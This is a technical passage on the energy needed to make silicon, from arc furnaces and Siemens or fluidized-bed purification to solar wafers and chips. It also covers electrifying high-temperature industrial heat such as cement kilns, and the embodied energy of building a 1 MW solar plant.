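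The furnace is a steel pot more than 10 m across, filled with quartz, coal, coke, charcoal and wood chips. Three carbon electrodes, each about 1.5 m thick, carry 50,000 to 100,000 amperes into the charge. Near their tips, some of the quartz turns into silicon monoxide gas. Carbon higher up captures most of the gas as it rises, and the rest escapes and burns to a fine silica dust. According to the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), a 35 MW furnace takes in 7.5 tonnes of quartz and 2.8 tonnes of reactive carbon per hour, and yields just over 3 tonnes of silicon and 1 tonne of silica.

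Furnaces in China typically use 11.5 to 13.5 kWh of electricity per kilogram of silicon, according to *High-Quality Development of Silicon-Based Energy Materials Industry of China* (Li, La and colleagues, 2026). SMM reports a minimum of 10.5 kWh in 2024, the same figure NTNU gave for well-run furnaces in 2016, which suggests that the best furnaces hardly improved over those eight years.

The carbon also supplies a lot of energy, which the electricity figures don't include. At NTNU's rates, a kilogram of silicon takes about 0.92 kg of carbon, which contains 8.4 kWh. With 12 kWh of electricity, the total is about 20 kWh, or 73 GJ per tonne. The silicon holds 9 kWh of that as chemical energy, and roughly 1 kWh more leaves as heat in the molten metal. Nearly all the rest escapes in the hot gas from the top, where the carbon monoxide burns in air. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2016) found that this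 gas carried away 47 to 55% of the energy supplied. They calculated that the gas from one furnace could generate 2.7 MW, or 23% of the electrical power the furnace drew.

Electrolysis could remove the oxygen from quartz without carbon, as aluminum smelting with inert anodes would from alumina. Jahrsengene and Osen (2026), in *Electrowinning of Silicon using SiO2*, point out that electricity would have to replace the energy that carbon now provides. Each silicon atom needs four electrons, so each volt across the cell adds 3.8 kWh per kilogram of silicon. A cell running at 4 volts with no wasted current would use 15 kWh per kilogram, which is more electricity than a furnace uses but less total energy.

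### Purifying silicon as a gas

Better raw materials can't make the furnace product pure enough for solar cells. Yasuda (2022) notes that silicon from this reaction stayed below 99.99% even when experimenters started with high-purity quartz and carbon. Most producers therefore turn the solid into a liquid that boils easily, distill it, and turn it back into silicon. At about 300 °C, powdered silicon reacts with hydrogen chloride:

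Si + 3 HCl → SiHCl₃ + H₂

Trichlorosilane boils at 32 °C, and most impurities form compounds that boil at other temperatures, so plants separate them by distillation. They distill the trichlorosilane three times for solar grade and five times for electronic grade. Hydrogen then reverses the reaction that formed the trichlorosilane, leaving pure silicon.

In theory this loop needs almost no net energy. Making the trichlorosilane releases roughly 2 kWh per kilogram, about as much as turning it back into silicon absorbs. Separating 1% of impurities from silicon takes a minimum of about 0.0014 kWh per kilogram, but Chinese plants use 54.5 kWh of electricity per kilogram on average.

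The Siemens reactor uses most of that electricity. It is a bell-shaped steel vessel with cooled walls, in which thin silicon rods stand upright. A current heats the rods to about 1,100 °C, and silicon from the gas deposits on them until they are 15 to 18 cm thick. The walls must stay cool to keep silicon from depositing on them too, so the rods radiate heat to them for days.

A square meter of silicon at 1,100 °C radiates about 140 kW. Brailovsky and colleagues report a growth rate of up to 1.9 mm an hour for solar-grade silicon. If that is the increase in the rod's diameter, each square meter gains 2.2 kg an hour, and a single rod would radiate roughly 64 kWh for every kilogram deposited. Real reactors use 35 to 45 kWh per kilogram because they hold many rods, which shield one another.

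The reactor also converts little of its gas on each pass, typically 10 to 20% of the silicon. Much of the remainder turns into silicon tetrachloride:

4 SiHCl₃ → Si + 3 SiCl₄ + 2 H₂

Plants separate the exhaust gases by cooling them and then turn the tetrachloride back into trichlorosilane with hydrogen and fresh silicon powder.

The yearly roadmap of the China Photovoltaic Industry Association, the country's solar trade body, tracks these steps. Its edition by Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *中国光伏产业发展路线图*, gives these averages for the Siemens process in 2024:

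| Step | Electricity (kWh per kg of polysilicon) |
|---|---|
| Deposition in the reactor | 41.5 |
| Converting tetrachloride back | 3.5 |
| Everything else | 9.5 |
| Total | 54.5 |

Distillation adds little to the energy total because plants run it on recovered heat. They reuse about 82% of the heat from the reactors, and the electricity that produced this heat is already counted. Purchased steam and other fuels add about 6 kWh per kilogram.

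### Making granules in a fluidized bed

The main alternative uses silane, SiH₄, which plants make from trichlorosilane. In a fluidized-bed reactor, gas flows upward through a bed of small silicon grains and keeps them suspended. The silane breaks up on the hot grains at roughly 650 °C:

SiH₄ → Si + 2 H₂

The grains grow, sink and leave at the bottom, while fresh seeds enter at the top. The grains have far more surface area than rods, nearly all the silane reacts in one pass, and the reactor doesn't have to cool down between batches.

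GCL Technology, the Chinese company that leads this process, announced in 2024 that it used 13.8 kWh of electricity per kilogram, according to OPIS's *China Tightens Energy Standards for Polysilicon, Wafers*. The roadmap gives a smaller electricity saving of 55 to 68% over the Siemens process, which works out to 17 to 25 kWh per kilogram.

Electricity is also the wrong measure for this comparison, because making and distilling silane takes about three times as much bought steam. OPIS converts GCL's 13.8 kWh to 1.7 kg of standard coal, far below China's strictest limit of 3.6 kg, but the limit also covers steam and fuel. With those included, granule makers use 3.7 to 4.2 kg of standard coal (30 to 34 kWh) per kilogram, according to *Polysilicon energy standard issued* (Fang, 2026). The Siemens average for 2025 was 6.8 kg (55 kWh), so granules save about 40% of the energy, not the 75% that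 the electricity figures suggest.

Granules made up 14.4% of Chinese polysilicon in 2024, and their share is projected to reach 23.9% by 2030, according to the roadmap. Dust and trapped hydrogen from the granules can disturb crystal makers' melts, which has slowed adoption.

### Twenty years of falling electricity use

Some solar energy studies still use figures of 100 kWh per kilogram or more, which describe plants of the early 2000s. The table uses the data that Brailovsky and colleagues collected.

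| Year | Electricity (kWh per kg) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 150 | Electronic grade, Wacker |
| 2018 | 71 | Solar grade, Chinese average |
| 2020 | 66.5 | Solar grade, Chinese average |
| 2022 | 60 | Solar grade, Chinese average |
| 2024 | 54.5 | Solar grade, Chinese average |
| 2030 | 49 | Solar grade, forecast |

Producing solar-grade silicon probably took about 100 kWh of electricity per kilogram in 2002. Brailovsky and colleagues estimated this by extending the recent trend backward. If the estimate is right, electricity use per kilogram has fallen by nearly half in two decades. It fell by 4.3% a year from 2018 to 2024, mainly because reactors became larger and held more rods. The forecast implies a decline of only 1.8% a year from now on.

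The best Siemens plants already use less energy than the 2030 forecast. Tongwei, the largest producer, reported 46 kWh/kg for 2024, and Fang puts most plants of the leading companies at 48 to 50 kWh/kg. TaiyangNews' *China Updates Solar PV Energy Consumption & Efficiency Standards* (2025) reports that the Chinese standard in force since 2024 allows existing plants up to 10.5 kg of standard coal per kilogram of polysilicon. From January 2027, the limit for the Siemens process will fall to 6.3 kg.

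In a peer-reviewed article, Li and colleagues report less favorable figures of 60 to 80 kWh per kilogram for Chinese plants and 40 for the international best. These figures look out of date, because the article also puts China's yearly polysilicon capacity at just over 500,000 tonnes, and China produced 1.82 million tonnes in 2024. Foreign producers don't appear to be ahead. Dividing Wacker's total electricity use in 2020 by its polysilicon output gives 92 kWh per kilogram, though some of that electricity went into other products.

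### Crystals and wafers for solar cells

Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, and the boundaries between them trap the charges that a solar cell must collect. Wafer makers therefore melt it in a quartz crucible at just over 1,414 °C, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull it upward while rotating it. The melt solidifies onto the seed as one long crystal.

Heating and melting silicon takes 0.85 kWh per kilogram, but pulling a crystal from the melt took 22.3 kWh per kilogram in 2024, including cutting the round crystal square. The furnace loses heat throughout the days it must keep the melt hot. Pulling faster would save energy, but freezing silicon gives off heat, which can only escape by conduction up through the crystal. If the crystal is pulled too fast for that heat to escape, it stops growing properly.

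Diamond-coated wires then saw the block into wafers. A wafer 182 mm square and 130 µm thick weighs about 10 g. A kilogram of block yields 69 of them, or 690 g, and the other 31% of the crystal becomes sawdust or broken pieces. The wire core is 33 to 35 µm thick, but the diamond grit widens the cut. The fine silicon sawdust oxidizes quickly and picks up metal and coolant, so most of it can't go straight back to the crystal puller.

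Sawing uses only 0.079 kWh of electricity per wafer, but the silicon it wastes has already been through the reactor and the crystal puller. In the next table, the figure for each step includes the electricity used to process the extra silicon that later steps lose. The losses and electricity figures come from the roadmap, except for the arc furnace.

| Step | Silicon leaving the step (kg per kg of wafers) | Electricity (kWh per kg of wafers) | Carbon, steam and fuel (kWh per kg of wafers) |
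|---|---|---|---|
| Arc furnace | 1.64 | 20 | 14 |
| Purification and deposition | 1.54 | 84 | 9 |
| Crystal pulling | 1.45 | 32 | – |
| Sawing | 1.00 | 8 | – |
| Total | | 144 | 23 |

Making silicon wafers from quartz takes a total of 167 kWh per kg, or 600 GJ per tonne, which is nearly 19 times the minimum energy needed to reduce the quartz. Purification uses 56% of the total and the arc furnace uses 20%. Producing the purified silicon as granules instead of rods would save around 40 kWh per kg.

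Thinner wafers spread the energy used to make silicon over more cells. Going from 130 to 110 µm, as makers of one cell type already do, gives about 12% more wafers per kilogram. But cheap polysilicon weakens the incentive to use thinner wafers, and those for the most common cell type became 5 µm thicker in 2024.

### Electronic grade

Silicon for chips has to grow more slowly so that the rods come out dense and even. Brailovsky and colleagues assume that the rods grow at 1 mm an hour instead of 1.9 and that energy use is proportional to time, which raises the energy for deposition from 35 to 66 kWh per kilogram. With a little extra for etching the surface, their model gives a total of 92 kWh per kilogram. Company reports imply 102 to 124 kWh if 90% of each producer's electricity is used to make polysilicon. Brailovsky and colleagues conclude that the range is 92 to 124 kWh, with up to 200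 for special products.

The study was done for a producer of electronic-grade silicon, and its company figures are based on estimated output, so the upper end of the range is less certain than the lower. Still, electronic-grade silicon is grown more slowly, which is a sound reason to expect its energy intensity to be well above that of solar grade.

Wafer makers pull this polysilicon into round crystals, usually 300 mm across, and control the pulling speed closely to avoid defects. They saw the crystal into slices, then grind, etch and polish them until the surface is almost perfectly flat. A finished 300 mm wafer is 775 µm thick and weighs 128 g. If half the polysilicon ends up in finished wafers, making the polysilicon for each wafer takes 24 to 32 kWh. Makers publish little about the energy used for pulling and polishing. Even if those steps took three times as much energy as making the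 polysilicon, the total would be no more than about 130 kWh per wafer.

### Why a finished chip takes so much more

A chip factory, or fab, uses many times that much energy on each wafer. *A Life-Cycle Energy and Inventory Analysis of Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametron Circuits* (2023) follows the usual accounting method, which adds up the energy used in every step of processing a wafer and divides the total by the number of working chips.

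Estimates of electricity use per wafer vary widely. *Carbon Per Transistor (CPT)* (2025) gives about 350 kg of carbon dioxide per 300 mm wafer for 7 nm chips and 450 kg for 5 nm chips. If all 450 kg came from electricity at 0.5 kg per kWh, the wafer would take 900 kWh, which is probably too low for an advanced fab. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, used roughly 25 TWh of electricity in 2023 and shipped about 12 million wafers, or around 2,000 kWh per wafer, though this average includes offices and older production lines.

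Dividing by the wafer's weight gives 7,000 to 16,000 kWh per kilogram, 50 to 110 times as much electricity as solar wafers take. *Challenges and complexities in application of LCA approaches* (2014) cites about 3 kWh to manufacture one processor. For a chip of 2 square centimeters, which weighs 0.36 g, that is about 8,000 kWh per kilogram, within the same range.

Chip fabrication uses a lot of energy because it repeats the same processes many times. An advanced wafer goes through around a thousand steps over two to three months. Machines deposit thin films, print patterns on them, etch away the unwanted parts and clean the surface, then start again for the next layer. Most of these steps take place in a vacuum or a plasma, so pumps and power supplies run almost constantly. Much of the remaining energy goes to filtering and cooling enormous volumes of air and making ultrapure water.

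Machines that print chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light draw about 1 MW each, according to *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024), which proposes a design that would need a tenth of that. At 160 wafers an hour, one exposure uses about 6 kWh per wafer, and twenty such layers use 125 kWh. That is about 6% of the 2,000 kWh the fab uses per wafer, so even the proposed design would save only a small part of the fab's energy.

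For chips, energy per unit area is a more useful measure than energy per kilogram, because the circuits occupy only the top few micrometers of the wafer and the rest is support. At 2,000 kWh per wafer, fabrication takes 2.8 kWh per square centimeter. If a wafer yields 60 working processors of 8 square centimeters each, fabricating one takes about 33 kWh, as much as a 700 W chip uses in two days of operation.

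### Is silicon a scarce or slow input?

Silicon makes up more than a quarter of the Earth's crust by weight. Producing the world's silicon metal takes about 11 million tonnes of quartz a year, compared with the billions of tonnes of limestone quarried for cement. Unlike copper production, silicon production is not constrained by ore grades.

High-purity quartz, which lines the crucibles used to pull silicon crystals, is harder to get. Each crucible wears out after about 3.7 tonnes of silicon. Li and colleagues report that a few companies in the United States and Norway dominate the supply, and that China still imports the best material. Chinese producers now make some of the purer sand, and researchers are trying to synthesize it, so the shortage comes from a lack of processing skill.

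Purification plants can expand quickly. China's polysilicon output grew from about 0.39 million tonnes in 2020 to 1.82 million in 2024, doubling every 1.8 years and exceeding demand. Caixin Global's *China's New Solar Power Capacity to Drop for First Time* (2026) puts capacity at more than 3.5 million tonnes at the end of 2025, and OPIS reports that producers used only about a third of it in the first half of 2026. Unsold stocks stood at around 500,000 tonnes.

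Tripling polysilicon output would need no new purification plants, but it would strain the steps before and after purification. A solar cell takes a little under 2 g of polysilicon per watt, so China's wafer factories, which can make 1,500 GW of wafers a year, could use only about 2.7 million tonnes a year. The arc furnaces would also have to supply another 2.2 million tonnes of silicon metal a year, which would take about 85 new 35 MW furnaces, or fewer if idle ones can restart.

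Beyond that point, growth depends on construction and power. According to the roadmap, a Siemens plant costs 80 million yuan per 1,000 tonnes of yearly capacity, and crystal-pulling equipment costs 44 million. A plant making 100,000 tonnes a year draws about 620 MW continuously. Electricity is also the largest cost of making polysilicon, and competitive plants pay 4 to 6 US cents per kWh, according to TaiyangNews' *Energy And Scale Reshape Polysilicon Manufacturing*. At 54.5 kWh per kilogram, their electricity costs $2.20 to $3.30 per kilogram of polysilicon. The price in China was below $4.50 per kilogram in mid-2025, less than most producers' cash costs, according to Bernreuter Research's *Polysilicon Industry Is Risking New Shortage* (2025).

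Chips need much less silicon. Wacker made about 13,000 tonnes of electronic-grade polysilicon in 2024. If half of it ended up in wafers, it would make 50 million of them, four times what TSMC ships in a year. An economy trying to make more processors would run short of fabs and the machines inside them long before it ran short of silicon.

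## Supplying heat above 1,000 °C with electricity

Aluminum smelters and silicon plants already run mainly on electricity, while cement kilns, blast furnaces and the furnaces that reheat steel burn fuel. In the European Union, electricity supplied about 4% of the energy that industry used for process heat in 2019 (77 of 1,861 TWh), according to *Direct electrification of industrial process heat* (Rehfeldt, Bussmann and Fleiter, 2024). An economy that ran entirely on solar panels would need electric replacements for the rest.

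### What fuel does besides heating

Burning fuel supplies heat, but its carbon or hydrogen can also remove oxygen from ore, and the combustion gas carries heat and powder through the equipment. Electric heaters replace only the heat. Removing oxygen without carbon requires electrolysis or hydrogen, and a plant without combustion needs either fans to circulate another gas or equipment that works without a gas stream.

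| Process | Temperature (°C) | What fuel or carbon does now | What electric heat could replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blast furnace | About 2,200 where the coke burns | Heat, oxygen removal, gas stream | Fuel for heating the air blast |
| Direct reduction of iron | 800–1,000 | Heat, oxygen removal, gas stream | Fuel for heating the gas |
| Reheating steel | 1,200 | Heat | All fuel |
| Steam for alumina refining | 140–270 | Heat | All fuel |
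| Calcining alumina | 1,000 | Heat, gas stream | All fuel |
| Aluminum smelting | 955–970 | Oxygen removal by carbon anodes | Nothing, already electric |
| Copper smelting | 1,200–1,300 | Heat beyond what the ore's sulfur gives | Most fuel |
| Cement calciner | 850–900 | Heat, gas stream | All fuel |
| Cement kiln | 1,450 | Heat, gas stream | All fuel |
| Silicon arc furnace | 2,000 | Oxygen removal by carbon | Nothing, already electric |

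Cement offers the most scope for electric heating because its chemistry needs no carbon. In a blast furnace, electricity could do little more than heat the air. The German furnace builder Otto Junker has developed a resistance heater that brings air to 1,200 °C, according to the trade journal Prozesswärme. Blast furnace stoves heat air to the same temperature. Heating the air electrically for a furnace that produces 10,000 tonnes of iron a day would take about 185 MW.

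Alumina refineries mostly need steam, which electric boilers already supply in other industries. Rehfeldt and colleagues give boiler sizes from 10 kW to more than 10 MW. A refinery making 2 million tonnes of alumina a year, at 7 GJ of steam per tonne, would need about 440 MW, or 44 boilers of 10 MW.

### Heating methods and their limits

Huber and Kolar (2026), in *Beyond-Tomorrow*, review the ways to turn electricity into high-temperature heat. The table combines their figures with typical values.

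| Method | Highest temperature (°C) | Share of electricity that becomes heat in the furnace or charge | Largest units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance elements | About 1,800 in air | Nearly all | Many elements together |
| Induction | 3,000 | About 60% for copper and aluminum, more for steel | 20 MW |
| Arc striking a melt | Well above steel's melting point | Can exceed 90% | Over 100 MW |
| Plasma torch | 5,000 or more in the gas | 85–89% | About 8 MW |
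| Microwaves | 2,200 | At most 85% | About 0.1 MW per industrial tube |
| Turbomachine | About 1,700 by design | Nearly all, after motor losses | Pilot machines |

These shares leave out the energy the furnace later loses through its walls and exhaust. Because of those losses, the scrap furnaces in the Chinese survey put only 57 to 81% of their energy into the steel.

A resistance element is a metal or ceramic rod that glows when current flows through it. Nickel-chromium alloys work up to about 1,200 °C, silicon carbide to about 1,600 °C and molybdenum disilicide to about 1,800 °C. Graphite and tungsten withstand higher temperatures but burn in air. Silicon carbide slowly turns to silica, which raises its resistance until the power supply can no longer drive enough current through it. Salt vapors, common in cement kilns, speed up the damage by attacking the protective silica layer. Fraunhofer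 IKTS's *Electrification of thermal processes* lists ceramic composites that resist corrosion and oxidation better than conventional elements.

In induction heating, a coil carrying alternating current induces currents in the charge, which heat it directly. This works for metals, but limestone and clay don't conduct, so a cement plant would have to heat them through a metal or graphite wall. Copper and aluminum billets conduct so well that the coil wastes much of the power. A 1 MW machine that instead spins the billet in the field of a superconducting magnet reached more than 80% efficiency. *Induction-heated resonant reactors for electrified thermochemistry* (2026) reports a coupling efficiency near 100% for a rolled-up reactor tuned to its coil. That figure includes losses in the coil but not in the power supply.

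An arc furnace sends its arc straight into the charge. In a plasma torch, gas blown through an arc between two internal electrodes comes out as a very hot jet. Huber and Kolar say that a direct arc transfers heat to the material about ten times better than a torch does. A torch also needs cooling water, which carries off some of the energy. Qasim (2025), in *Experimental studies of heat transfer in cement rotary kilns*, measured an efficiency of 85 to 89% for a 300 kW torch running on carbon dioxide.

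Microwaves heat some materials from the inside by making their molecules rotate. The tubes that generate them last about 10,000 hours, just over a year of continuous use, and are far too small for a kiln.

A turbomachine heats gas without a hot element. An electric motor spins blades that accelerate the gas, and fixed vanes then slow it abruptly, which turns its kinetic energy into heat. Stopping gas that is moving at 600 meters per second warms it by about 160 °C, so the gas has to pass the blades several times. *ChemZIP* (2025), a paper on modeling such machines, puts their power density at 500 times that of heat exchange through a furnace's surfaces. The Finnish company Coolbrook is developing a turbomachine for cement calciners and kilns. Its blades would have to survive hot, dusty gas, and the gas would still have to transfer its heat to the powdered raw material.

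### The power one kiln needs

A kiln making 3,000 tonnes of clinker a day at 3.4 GJ per tonne uses 10,200 GJ a day, or 118 MW continuously. About 60% of this, or 71 MW, goes to the calciner, which runs at 900 °C, a temperature that resistance elements can reach. The other 47 MW goes to the rotary kiln, where the material has to reach 1,450 °C.

Delivering the same heat with torches that are 86% efficient would draw 137 MW and take eighteen of the largest torches. A feasibility study by the cement maker Heidelberg Materials, quoted in Global Cement's *Heating up cement kilns* (2025), estimated about 170 MW for a plant making a million tonnes of cement a year. *Renewable Electrified Cement Production* (Quevedo Parra and Romano, 2026) models a fully electric plant in detail. Its result comes to 165 MW at 3,000 tonnes a day, including the mills, the fans, and the equipment that purifies and compresses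 the captured carbon dioxide.

### Trials so far

The trials have been hundreds of times smaller than a full plant.

| Trial | Power (MW) | Share of 118 MW | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance-heated kiln, Slite, Sweden | 0.14 | 0.12% | Calcined limestone, with 52% of the heat lost through the shell |
| Plasma-heated kiln, Slite, 2025 | 0.3 | 0.25% | Ran for 54 hours without stopping |
| Plasma-heated furnace, Skövde, Sweden | 1 | 0.8% | Planned for 2026, with tests into 2027 |

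Qasim's resistance-heated kiln was less than 3 m long and had three silicon carbide rods along its axis. It processed 45 kg of limestone an hour and used about 11 GJ per tonne, six times the heat the reaction needs, mainly because a small kiln loses heat through a large surface for its volume. Each rod gave off about 47 kW, so a 118 MW plant would need about 2,500. In Qasim's tests, the rods did not bring the material to clinker temperature, and only a propane flame with extra oxygen did.

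Heidelberg Materials heated its plasma kiln by blowing in carbon dioxide at more than 5,000 °C. The exhaust gas was 60% carbon dioxide, and the company is aiming for 99%, which would make the carbon dioxide much easier to capture. The jet was hotter and shorter than a normal flame and made the clinker more reactive. Burning no fuel also kept ash out of the clinker, which removes one cause of uneven quality, according to Global Cement's *Heidelberg Materials conducts successful tests using plasma heated kiln at Slite plant*.

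SaltX, a Swedish company, heats the powder with plasma in a calciner of its own design. *Kiln electrification is one step nearer*, in International Cement Review, reports that some runs up to February 2025 converted 99% of the carbonate. In April 2026, SaltX and the Swiss cement maker Holcim announced clinker made with electricity alone, according to S&P Global. SaltX calcined Holcim's raw meal at its test center in Hofors and then sintered it in a separate electric reactor, without using a rotary kiln. Chemical Engineering describes the result as a proof of concept.

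PyroGenesis, a Canadian torch maker, agreed to deliver a megawatt-scale system for a European calciner in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Cement's *PyroGenesis signs €815,000 contract with European cement producer to test plasma torch*. The customer plans to test it for nine months.

Faster heating might allow smaller equipment. In August 2026 researchers from Stanford and Berkeley reported that plasma above 2,400 °C turned raw materials into clinker within seconds, nearly 100 times faster than usual (Engineers Ireland's *US harnesses 2,400°C plasma to make cement 100 times faster*). Pixel Magazine's *Plasma em vez de fornos a carvão* (2026) gives a thermal efficiency of 80%, compared with 30% for an ordinary kiln. The 30% is too low for a modern plant, since a kiln with five cyclone stages puts 56% of its heat into the reactions. If 80% held at full scale, a tonne of clinker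 would take about 2.2 GJ of electricity, but it is hard to estimate the losses of a plant running all year from laboratory samples.

### Storing heat for the night

A kiln has to run day and night because its brick lining cracks if it is often cooled and reheated. Storing heat is one way to run it on solar power. Heaters warm a stack of bricks by day, and fans blow gas through the stack at night. Firebrick holds about 1 kJ per kilogram per degree, so a tonne that cools by 500 °C releases 0.5 GJ. Supplying 118 MW for 14 hours takes about 5,900 GJ, or 12,000 tonnes of brick. Carbon blocks hold about twice as much heat per degree and can swing between 2,000 and 1,000 °C, so 3,000 tonnes would be enough. They need a sealed container because hot carbon burns in air.

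In October 2025 the US company Rondo Energy announced that a 100 MWh brick heat store was operating at a California oil field to make steam. A store of that size would supply the example kiln for 51 minutes.

Gas from a brick heat store is never hotter than the bricks. This limit is not a problem for a calciner, but making clinker requires bricks well above 1,450 °C. Electrified Thermal Solutions, a US startup, makes firebricks that heat up when electricity passes through them, with a target of 1,800 °C. Holcim plans to install two of the startup's units, according to Canary Media's *In a first, cement giant to tap thermal batteries for cleaner heat*.

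A cement plant can also store calcined meal, its half-finished product. Quevedo Parra and Romano modeled an electric calciner that runs at up to 150% of its normal rate when power is plentiful and at 20% when it is scarce, while the kiln draws on silos of the meal. They estimate that this storage costs €0.17 per kWh, compared with €300 per kWh for batteries. The meal has to cool before it goes into the silo, which raises the kiln's fuel use by 12%.

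### Wear, powder, price and the grid

Plasma torch electrodes last only 500 to 1,000 hours, according to Quevedo Parra and Romano, so each torch in a kiln running 8,000 hours a year would need 8 to 16 changes a year. Their cost estimate assumes two changes a year at first and one every two years later on. The 54 hours at Slite were far too short to test those replacement rates. But a plant with eighteen torches and a few spares could change them one at a time. The US company Radom has also built a 1 MW torch without electrodes. World Cement's *RADOM Corporation develops 1 MW electrodeless plasma torch* reports that a demonstration with Argonne National Laboratory is planned for August 2026.

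Small trials are less useful for showing how well heat reaches the powder. More than 80% of the heat reaching the material in a rotary kiln arrives as radiation. Glowing soot and ash emit much of that radiation in a coal flame, but a plasma jet contains neither. Qasim found that the radiation from a carbon dioxide jet peaked near the torch and then fell rapidly. According to a model of an 8 MW plasma kiln that Qasim cites, adding particles to the jet or tilting the torch could make up the shortfall. The calciner has a different problem, because today's plants use combustion gas to keep the powder suspended. Quevedo Parra and Romano avoid this by letting the powder fall through a heated tube or tumble in a drum.

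Resistance and induction heaters for high temperatures are on the market but little used, mainly because fossil energy costs much less (Fraunhofer ISI's *Electrification of industrial heat*). At the prices Quevedo Parra and Romano assume for Italy, waste-derived fuel for a tonne of clinker costs about €17, and the extra electricity that replaces it costs €83. A carbon price of €100 per tonne would add about €30 to the fuel's cost, so the fuel would still be cheaper. Quevedo Parra and Romano find that refitting a plant to burn its fuel in oxygen and capture the carbon dioxide is cheaper than electrifying it, unless clean power is very cheap and carbon dioxide pipelines are scarce.

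A study of a German forge that heats steel to 1,200 °C concluded that gas is cheaper today but that electric furnaces with heat storage are the safer long-term choice (FM Business Daily, *New case study on electrification and thermal energy storage for the industry*, 2026). The European Union is offering €1 billion to help plants switch to electric heat, including electric cement kilns, in an auction due to open in December 2026 (International Cement Review, *EU heat auction opens funding route for electric cement kilns*, 2026).

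A conventional plant of the example's size draws about 16 MW from the grid, and a fully electric one would draw ten times as much. That is a sixth of what an aluminum smelter the size of Qatalum uses, so the connection would be expensive but not unusual. Heat storage would require a larger connection, and a plant that collected a whole day's heat in ten hours of sunshine would need 283 MW for its heaters alone.

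### What happens to the energy per tonne

An electric cement plant has no flames, so it cannot use the hot air from the clinker cooler for combustion. Clinker leaves the cooler at about 100 °C, according to *NEUP Cement Calcination Project Updates* (Balbier, Bucks and colleagues, 2026), so the air takes up about 1.5 GJ per tonne of clinker. The plant must find another use for that heat, such as preheating part of the meal.

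Qasim's measurements, scaled up to a 62 MW kiln, suggest that electric heating would still save energy, with 60% of the energy reaching the material with resistance heating and 45% with propane. But this estimate covers only the kiln, so it counts the propane kiln's hot exhaust as a loss, although a preheater tower would recover much of that heat. The figures from Quevedo Parra and Romano cover the whole clinker plant. The last column assumes that power stations are 40% efficient.

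| Plant | Fuel (GJ per tonne of clinker) | Electricity (GJ) | Final energy (GJ) | Primary energy (GJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, no capture | 3.21 | 0.47 | 3.68 | 4.4 |
| Coal burned in oxygen, with capture | 3.42 | 1.01 | 4.43 | 5.9 |
| Coal, capture with a solvent | 3.21 | 2.43 | 5.64 | 9.3 |
| Electric calciner, kiln on waste fuel, with capture | 1.39 | 3.33 | 4.72 | 9.7 |
| All electric, with capture | 0 | 4.75 | 4.75 | 11.9 |

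A fully electrified plant uses 29% more final energy than a coal plant without capture. Compressing the carbon dioxide probably explains less than a third of the increase, and most of the rest must come from torch losses and poorer heat recovery. The electric plant uses 16% less final energy than a coal plant that captures its emissions with a solvent.

The gain from electrification is clearer in steel reheating, because simple gas furnaces lose more heat up the chimney. Heating a tonne of steel to 1,200 °C takes about 0.8 GJ. A good gas furnace uses perhaps 1.3 GJ, and an electric one at 85% efficiency would use 0.94 GJ. Final energy use falls by more than a quarter, while electricity use rises from almost nothing to 260 kWh per tonne. Rehfeldt expects smaller efficiency gains at high temperatures than at low ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Electrifying industrial heat*.

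Making all the world's clinker in fully electric plants would take about 3,600 TWh a year, or 11% of current world electricity supply. As with hydrogen steelmaking, an economy short of generating capacity could grow faster by continuing to burn coal.

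## Energy needed to build a generator, a robot and a factory

Multiplying the weight of each material in a machine by that material's energy per tonne, then adding the results, gives a first estimate of the energy needed to build the machine. The table lists final energy for the five materials, from the mine or quarry to the product that factories buy.

| Material | Thermodynamic minimum (GJ per tonne) | Best plant | Average | Electricity as a share of the average |
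|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel from ore, rolled | 8 | 20 | 24 | 5% |
| Aluminum from bauxite | 32 | 83 | 87 | 58% |
| Copper from ore | under 1 | 33–37 | 44–52 | about half |
| Cement | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 12% |
| Polysilicon | 32 | 190 | 300 | 80% |

The steel figures include about 2 GJ for mining and transport. The best aluminum figure combines Norsk Hydro's pilot smelter with an average refinery. The best copper figure is due more to rich ore (1% copper) than to a good plant. The best polysilicon plants make granules.

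### A solar plant

*Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems 2026*, from the IEA's solar power research program (IEA PVPS), lists what goes into current panels. Its silicon data come from 83 studies of individual factories. Panels with TOPCon cells, the most common type, deliver 232 W per square meter in full sun, so one megawatt takes 4,310 square meters. They weigh 12.5 kg per square meter, most of it glass.

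The table shows the energy needed to make the materials for a 1 MW plant on open ground, calculated as each material's weight times its energy intensity. The panel weights come from the inventory. The weights of the supports, cables and concrete are typical values, as are the energy intensities of glass and plastics. The plastics figure includes the oil and gas that become part of the plastic.

| Part | Tonnes per MW | GJ per tonne | GJ per MW |
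|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon wafers | 1.3 | 600 | 800 |
| Turning wafers into cells | – | – | 260 |
| Glass | 42 | 12 | 500 |
| Aluminum frames | 4.6 | 87 | 400 |
| Plastics | 5.4 | 75 | 400 |
| Assembling the panels | – | – | 50 |
| Steel supports | 40 | 24 | 960 |
| Copper in panels, cables and transformers | 3 | 48 | 140 |
| Aluminum cables | 1.5 | 87 | 130 |
| Inverters | – | – | 60 |
| Concrete | 30 | 0.4 | 10 |
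| **Plant** | | | **3,710** |
| Batteries, 2.5 MWh | – | – | 1,500 |
| Share of a 100 km power line | 2.5 | – | 90 |
| **Plant, batteries and line** | | | **5,300** |

Silicon makes up about 1% of the plant's weight, but wafers and cells account for 29% of the energy needed to build it. Steel supports are second at 26%. Their weight varies with wind, soil and design, and the total would be about 3,500 GJ with 30 tonnes of supports and about 4,200 GJ with 60 tonnes. Using recycled steel for the supports would save about 700 GJ, if there were enough scrap.

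The silicon figure can be checked against IEA PVPS data, which list the electricity, heat and carbon used and the silicon lost at each step from quartz to wafer. Together these give about 160 kWh per kilogram of wafers, close to the 167 kWh from the Chinese roadmap. In the factories IEA PVPS covers, nearly half of the silicon that goes into the crystal pullers is offcuts from earlier crystals. Reusing offcuts avoids purifying new silicon, but the factory has to melt and pull them again.

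The data probably describe better-than-average factories, because they come from a French tender that favors low-carbon panels. The energy needed also depends on the panel's design. At the same energies per tonne, a megawatt of panels with the older PERC cells takes about 2,800 GJ, compared with 2,400 GJ for TOPCon. PERC panels are less efficient, so a megawatt needs 7% more area, and their frames contain 50% more aluminum.

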